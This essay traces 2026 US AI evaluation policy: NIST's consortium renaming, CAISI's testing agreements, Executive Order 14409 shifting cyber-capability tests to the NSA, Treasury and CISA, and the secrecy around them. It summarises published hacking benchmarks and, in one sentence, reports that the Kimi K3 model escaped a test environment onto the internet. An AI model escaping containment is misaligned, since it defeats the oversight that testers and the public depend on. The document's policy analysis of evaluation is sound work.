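The British announcement does not say who proposed dropping "safety". American pressure is a reasonable guess, since Lutnick had dropped the word six months earlier and his office hosted the meeting. But Britain had also replaced it with "security" in its institute's name, and the new title suited the priorities in the members' 2024 mission statement. Most members had put their AI offices outside measurement agencies, yet they agreed to a name that a metrology institute could have used.

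In May 2026, NIST renamed its AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. It had founded the consortium in 2023 so that companies, universities and other organisations could help develop ways to test AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), NIST promised "a new measurement science" with "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics" to promote the development and responsible use of "safe and trustworthy AI". The White House used nearly the same sentence in its July 2025 plan, but there the metrics were meant to promote "the development of AI". NIST (2026) kept the sentence when it announced the new name, and changed the aim to "the development and use of AI". By October, after the official vocabulary had changed again, NIST was inviting organisations to help develop "super intelligence" with the same proven, scalable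 and interoperable techniques.

In 2023, NIST listed 17 kinds of expertise that it wanted from members. By October 2026 it had kept ten of them, including metrology, governance and psychometrics (the science of psychological testing), and had added security vulnerabilities. It had removed safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness, red-teaming, cooperation between people and AI, and methods for studying technology in its social setting. Some of the removed entries are ways of testing AI, so NIST did not keep every kind of measurement.

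NIST gave the consortium six task groups:

- One writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for testing AI, which NIST then hands to the private bodies that agree standards.
- Another develops tools for a NIST programme that assesses the risks and impacts of AI.
- A third collects the gaps and open questions in the science of evaluation.
- A group run with IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funder, studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack in language models.
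- A documentation group designs templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests.
- The chemical and biological security group, restarted from the old consortium, shares methods for evaluating AI in those fields.

Before this, more than 280 organisations had joined the consortium, but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* found that NIST had published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements. In July 2026, NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* said that much of the earlier work would continue and that activity would "resume in earnest" in August. Members may publicly describe their part in the consortium only in wording that NIST supplies, which includes a statement that NIST does not evaluate commercial products there. This clause in the research agreement reflects the agency's caution about brand names, which predates the battery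 additive affair.

### Testing for buyers and with developers

Federal departments buy AI from the companies whose models CAISI tests. In March 2026 CAISI signed a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing and runs USAi, a platform where federal staff can try out AI models. GSA wanted agencies to adopt AI faster, more securely and with more confidence. CAISI would help GSA choose and interpret benchmarks and test models on real federal work, according to FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments*. ExecutiveGov reported that CAISI would also help agencies measure how systems perform after deployment.

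The arrangement resembles how the Brooks Act of 1965 divided work between the buyer and the standards agency. NIST described CAISI's contribution as "gold-standard measurement science".

The GSA was also drafting a clause for AI contracts that would let the government test systems for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and other factors. Trump had ordered agencies to avoid what he called "woke" AI, and FedScoop could not establish whether the new evaluations would test for this. The GSA did not answer questions about its criteria or whether it would publish the results. CAISI could give sound advice on sampling and uncertainty here too, but that advice would not settle what counts as an ideological answer.

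On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before and after release. MeriTalk notes that these built on the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which CAISI had renegotiated to reflect the new administration's priorities. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reported that the office had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements. The total does not show how thorough the tests were or whether a company changed a model because of them.

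Under the agreements, developers often supplied models with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers could see what a model could do and not just what it would refuse. Experts from other agencies could take part through a task force that CAISI convened. Lutnick had given CAISI the lead on unclassified evaluations only, but the new agreements also supported testing in classified settings. Even so, CAISI's director, Chris Fall, justified the agreements by the need for "independent, rigorous measurement science". *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that CAISI had also begun working with the non-profit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI while keeping data confidential.

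CAISI published few of its evaluations. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of the plan, lists three that were public by late August 2026, including one conducted with the British institute. All three concern Chinese models. Publishing evaluations of Chinese models suits a government that wants to compare itself with a rival. It is also safer for NIST, because a Chinese developer, unlike Jess Ritchie, has no senators on its side.

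### Habit, shared interest or convenient words

NIST may have just continued its usual work. That would explain why the consortium's sentence about measurement science survived so many policy changes, why NIST still writes early drafts of standards for private bodies to finish, and why its division of work with the GSA is familiar. Congress had given NIST lasting duties on AI, so the agency would have had a measurement programme even without CAISI.

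NIST's measurement tradition doesn't explain what the agency dropped. That tradition had included measuring unfairness since NIST's 2019 face recognition report, so an agency following only its habits would have kept fairness on the consortium's list next to metrology. Habit wouldn't have led NIST to look for Communist Party talking points either. The White House also gave NIST more evaluation work, when it could have left the existing programme alone.

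Members of both parties wanted information about AI. In December 2024 a House task force, led by a Republican and a Democrat, published 89 recommendations, and the House Science Committee (2026) lists advancing AI evaluations as a point on which it agreed with Trump's plan. Biden's order and Lutnick's announcement both listed cyberattacks and biological threats as subjects to test. A president of either party would want to know whether a new model could help someone attack a power station. This shared interest is the best explanation for the tests of unreleased models, which expanded to more companies under an administration that disliked the word "safety".

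The idea that officials wanted test results to make decisions explains the rest less well. A government eager for information would hardly have let the consortium go quiet or kept its testing office on about $10 million a year. The Wilson Center also found no public record of how agencies use CAISI's findings when they buy AI or protect critical infrastructure, but this is only weak evidence against the idea because the most important uses may be secret.

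The language of measurement also helped, because people with opposite aims could accept it. Suppose CAISI finds that a model can break into a bank's computers. An official worried about safety would see a danger in the score, while one worried about China might see an American lead. Both can support funding the test without agreeing on why it matters. NIST could study misinformation as a problem for intelligence analysts while the White House wanted the word removed from NIST's risk framework. Ten governments with different views on regulation could also agree to put "measurement" in the Network's name.

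Lawmakers had linked the office with measurement even while it had "safety" in its name. The U.S. Senate bill *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* put its section on the institute under the heading of voluntary standards, metrics, evaluation tools and testbeds. Lutnick could remove "safety" from the name without inventing a new description of the work.

But neutral words don't explain why companies handed over unreleased models with their safeguards removed. Someone in government had to want the results, and the companies had to see a reason to cooperate. The words also stop being neutral when an official specifies what to measure. In NIST's face recognition report, bias meant that software made more errors with some groups of people than with others. In the GSA's draft clause, the word appears alongside ideological content, and a buyer would learn almost nothing about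 one meaning from a test designed for the other.

Britain's institute, which is not part of a measurement agency, also dropped bias as a priority under Labour. Politicians in both countries decided which risks to measure, and the US institute's place within NIST did not keep subjects that NIST already knew how to test from being dropped.

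## June to December 2026: US model testing moves towards security agencies and the White House

In June 2026 President Trump put security and finance officials in charge of testing how well the most advanced models can hack computers, and left NIST with an advisory role. Testing continued, and OpenAI submitted its newest model, but officials kept the new methods and results secret. The continued testing is some evidence that the United States did not test AI only because a measurement agency was in charge of the subject.

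### Executive Order 14409

Trump's order followed a scare about Anthropic's model Mythos. In April the company announced that it would at first give Mythos only to selected partners, so that they could strengthen their defences against cyberattacks (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, feared for the financial sector. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, listened to his concerns, which may explain why the Treasury got a leading role in an order about computer security.

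A draft from May would have given federal agencies 90 days to test new models, according to CyberScoop. Trump postponed the signing hours before it was due, saying he did not want the government to slow innovation. On 2 June, he signed a version that allowed 30 days.

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), divided the testing work mainly among the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), and gave them 60 days. The NSA intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks, while CISA helps to protect civilian ones.

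| Task | Who carries it out | NIST's part |
|---|---|---|
| Develop classified tests of cyber capabilities | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Consulted |
| Set the threshold for a "covered frontier model" | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Consulted |
| Make the final determination | Director of the NSA, after consulting cyber, science and defence officials | None |
| Design a voluntary framework for access to models | Treasury, NSA, CISA, with developers | Consulted |
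| Select trusted partners for early access | The government and the developer | Not stated |

A company with a nearly finished model that is very good at finding software flaws can ask the government whether the model counts as a covered frontier model. Officials test it on the classified benchmark, and if it reaches the threshold, the company can let the government examine it for up to 30 days. The company and the government also choose trusted partners, who get the model early to make critical infrastructure more secure. Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, though press reports usually describe them as coming before public release. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days.

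The company may also ignore all this, because Trump wrote into the order that nothing in this part of it authorises compulsory licensing or clearance of new models. The security agencies therefore gained no more power over a release than NIST had. Mythos frightened the Treasury, but so far this has led to another voluntary test rather than the binding rules that an explanation based on political ease would predict. The arrangement with trusted partners also seems to copy what Anthropic had just done with Mythos.

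The wording of Trump's order leaves some doubt about how much the NSA's director decides. The three bodies "determine the threshold", and the next sentence leaves "such a determination" to the director, which could mean the threshold, the verdict on a particular model, or both. The Federation of American Scientists takes it to mean both in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026). Budd (2026), a Republican senator, wrote to the White House that he thought the order let the director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

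The order does not mention CAISI, NIST's testing office. A classified benchmark fell outside CAISI's mandate, although its May agreements with companies already allowed for classified testing. Some officials thought the order gave work CAISI was already doing to a new group, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

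### The framework that nobody published

A White House official said that the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline, 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went over the finished version with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three unnamed sources who said that day that only participating companies would learn the details. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found that the framework had still not been released on 10 September, and that there was no sign of when it might be.

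Public knowledge of the framework's contents also comes from unnamed people who heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model is a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and risks to national security. "Closed" means that the company does not let others download the model. The framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review, during which the model would be kept in a high-security environment. Few employees could use it, and detailed records would show who had opened it.

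Officials also encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they planned to release. This is sound measurement practice, because a result for an early version may not hold for the released model. But a company that learns of a problem a month before release has less time to fix it than one that learns of it during training.

Excluding open models is harder to justify on security grounds. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot take it back or add safeguards to their copies, so testing before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. However, many of the strongest open models come from China, and their developers would be unlikely to give them to the NSA. The White House also wanted American companies to keep up with Chinese ones, and staff from Nvidia, whose chief executive champions open models, attended the August meetings.

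According to CBS News, neither the government nor a company has to publish the results of a review or disclose that one took place. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", but outsiders cannot tell whether the review changed the model.

Smaller companies have a more practical complaint. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) points out that much of the industry doesn't know which models count, what the thresholds are or who the trusted partners will be, so a start-up cannot tell whether its next model will interest the government. A group of senators, in a letter published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026), warned against "opaque, case-by-case restrictions" on American systems while Chinese models looked cheaper and more predictable, and asked for a clear public framework.

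Moving the tests to the NSA may have changed the tests themselves less than how much the public is told about them. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. If it does, companies are still handing over much the same models for much the same purpose, which is consistent with governments testing because they need the information. The secrecy and the narrow focus on hacking fit the NSA, which deals in secrets and computer security.

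### What the office stopped publishing

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they put the order into effect. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was reportedly among them. The sources said the officials worried that people could use models such as Mythos for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models for the government.

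Members of Congress objected. Budd wrote to Cairncross on 26 June, before the August date AP gives for their questions, asking that CAISI be able to publish "to the extent possible". He valued its public comparisons of Chinese and American models because they helped companies avoid unsafe Chinese ones. On 13 August Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with China, asked Lutnick to justify the halt. He also cited reports that CAISI had removed documents about its agreements with companies and had stopped publishing findings on propaganda in Chinese models. In his July 2025 plan, Trump had asked CAISI to research such propaganda and, as appropriate, publish the results.

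Yet CAISI issued two reports on named models in July, a month after the reported instruction. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, found that the model's overall abilities were similar to those of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released about six months earlier. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study with the British institute, examined a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Including two earlier reports on DeepSeek's models, CAISI had published at least four assessments, one more than the Wilson Center listed.

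All four concern Chinese models that anyone can download. The instruction may never have applied to such models, or officials may have enforced it only later. As of mid-November, NIST's news list contained no new report on a named model after Kimi K3, so if officials had made an exception for Chinese models in July, CAISI had stopped using it.

The office stopped publishing findings about particular models but continued to publish general methods, so AP's statement that it "has stopped publishing its research" is too broad. In October it published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate models, according to NIST. By then, AI companies had disclosed that their models were involved in cyberattacks, and Kimi K3 had reportedly escaped from a test environment onto the internet. In November the office published its draft guide to studies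 of how much AI helps people.

This line resembles the bureau's old caution about brand names, but in 2026 the reported reason was security, and the order to stop came from outside the agency. The office fell back on writing guidance, which also fits the inheritance explanation, but this is weak evidence of habit because guidance was the kind of publication that officials still allowed it.

### What others can check in an open test

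Outside researchers can check part of the Kimi K3 assessment, which they could not do if it were secret. One of its tests is ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that they can run themselves. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs inside the Chrome browser, and measures how far a model gets in turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, at which an attacker can run any program on the target, while the strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

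In another test, UK AISI and CAISI used a simulated company network with about 20 computers. The full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable models completed it in six and seven. The institutes add that the network has no defenders, that the model faces no penalty for setting off alarms, and that the designers deliberately left a way in.

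Because the institutes published the counts, readers can also calculate how uncertain the result is. One success in ten attempts is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true success rate from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The test shows that Kimi K3 can complete the attack, but gives only a very rough estimate of how often it would succeed.

The institutes also placed the models on a common scale of hacking ability, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has even odds on a task, a model 400 points above it has odds of ten to one:

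chance of success = 10 / (10 + 1) ≈ 91 per cent

This is close to the statistical model that NIST recommended for benchmarks in February. The institutes warn that Kimi K3's position on the scale is less certain than the others, because they estimated it from ExploitBench alone.

Outsiders do not know the classified benchmark's tasks, the number of attempts, the safeguards in place during the test, the uncertainty or the threshold. The NSA may specify all of this carefully, and a secret measurement can be a good one. But metrologists publish their methods so that other laboratories can repeat the work and find mistakes. If the framework really does not define a national security risk, even two competent reviewers with security clearances could examine the same model and disagree, just as two people who measure a steel rod at different temperatures can get different lengths.

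NIST also hid test data in its speech contests, but the teams knew the metric and saw one another's scores. The order lets officials keep the metric and scores secret too. The bureau's confidential test reports are a precedent for this.

### The case for secrecy

Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. If the NSA tests models on flaws that nobody has repaired yet, its benchmark is a list of ways to break into computers. A foreign intelligence service could use early results to decide which unreleased model is most worth stealing. Budd, who wanted more publication, also named theft by adversaries as a risk. Companies would be less willing to share unreleased models without a promise of confidentiality. The threshold may also be worth hiding, because a developer who knew it could adjust a model to score just below it.

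These reasons apply less well to the rest of the framework. An attacker gains little from knowing how a company applies for a review, what qualifies a trusted partner or how long the government keeps its access. Once a model is on sale, attackers can test it themselves, so a report on its general abilities is less useful to them than to a hospital deciding whether to upgrade its defences. In the Kimi K3 assessment, two governments published a detailed result about hacking without including instructions for it.

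AP compares AI testing with the work of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls, publishes the data so that buyers can choose safer cars, and sets safety standards. The comparison suits tests of reliability better than tests of hacking, because publishing crash data does not help anyone cause a crash. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research group, told AP that treating model safety as a matter of national security overshadows risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. Most of those risks can be assessed without classified tests.

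### Outside assessors with security clearances

On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, published a proposal to keep the benchmark secret but let others check it. Its author, Mingyan Liu, objects that the NSA's director sets the standard and also decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside has both the expertise and the access to catch an error.

Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint some federally funded research and development centres as assessors. Universities or non-profit companies run these centres under long-term government contracts. Her candidates include MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They already have secure buildings, suitable staff and experience with the agencies concerned. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the companies whose models they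 would assess. Federal agencies would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services after an outside assessment.

Her other proposal would have NIST, in consultation with the NSA and CISA, publish criteria for trusted partners based on what an organisation does. A regional electricity company could then see whether it qualified for early access to a model, and a company that officials had turned down could see why. NIST routinely writes public criteria with other agencies, and doing so here would reveal nothing about the benchmark.

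The Federation of American Scientists concedes that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts and facilities. Time may be the harder part, because the government has at most 30 days with a model before trusted partners get it, and a second team would need some of those days to repeat the tests. Officials could save time by having the assessors check the benchmark in advance and repeat only the tests with close results.

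The centres would also be more independent of AI companies than of the government. The Defense Department, to which the NSA belongs, would choose them and already pays for much of their work. The centres could find a faulty calculation, but might hesitate to say that the department was measuring the wrong thing. Still, having a second laboratory repeat a secret test would restore one of metrology's main safeguards without requiring publication.

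### Two departures, a new name and the White House

While other agencies built the new process, NIST's office lost two directors. In April Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, lost the post after four days. Khanna writes that many people blamed the administration's hostility to Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Chris Fall took over later that month and resigned in July. Khanna cites reports that the White House forced both men out, but the Commerce Department confirmed only Fall's resignation. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP* that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of the office as well. He still held both posts in November.

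In September a presidential order made "super intelligence", or SI, the government's official term for AI. By the end of the month NIST had renamed its main page on the subject *Super intelligence* (2017). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) that autumn. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists the same tasks that Lutnick gave the center in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI".

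NIST formally had more control over the office than before, because NIST's own director ran it, but the staff were moving closer to the President. In October The Information reported a plan to move three of the office's officials to the White House. In November AP reported that officials at CAISSI had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. AP relied on two former government officials who did not want to be named, and the White House did not answer its specific questions. The two reports may describe the same change at different stages, and neither shows that CAISSI has formally left NIST.

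Trump had also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the Pentagon's chief technology officer among its members. In September Trump had asked AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, without saying how the government would monitor it. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights organisation, asked what government testing was for if the companies tested themselves or hired their own evaluators. One answer is that a company can limit or dismiss an evaluator it has hired, although it can also decline a voluntary government test.

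Some people see an advantage in the move, because an office close to the President may get more attention and money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes a draft bill by Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan that would authorise $100 million for the office, ten times its annual allocation. They had not introduced the bill by July, and a procedural rule stopped an attempt to add similar funding to another bill.

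Critics fear that the White House could change or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry. AP gives no example of an altered finding at CAISSI, but as long as the office publishes nothing about American models, outsiders would have no original report to compare with an altered one. In the battery additive case, the bureau's verdict was already public, so Sinclair Weeks had to defend his treatment of Allen Astin in the Senate.
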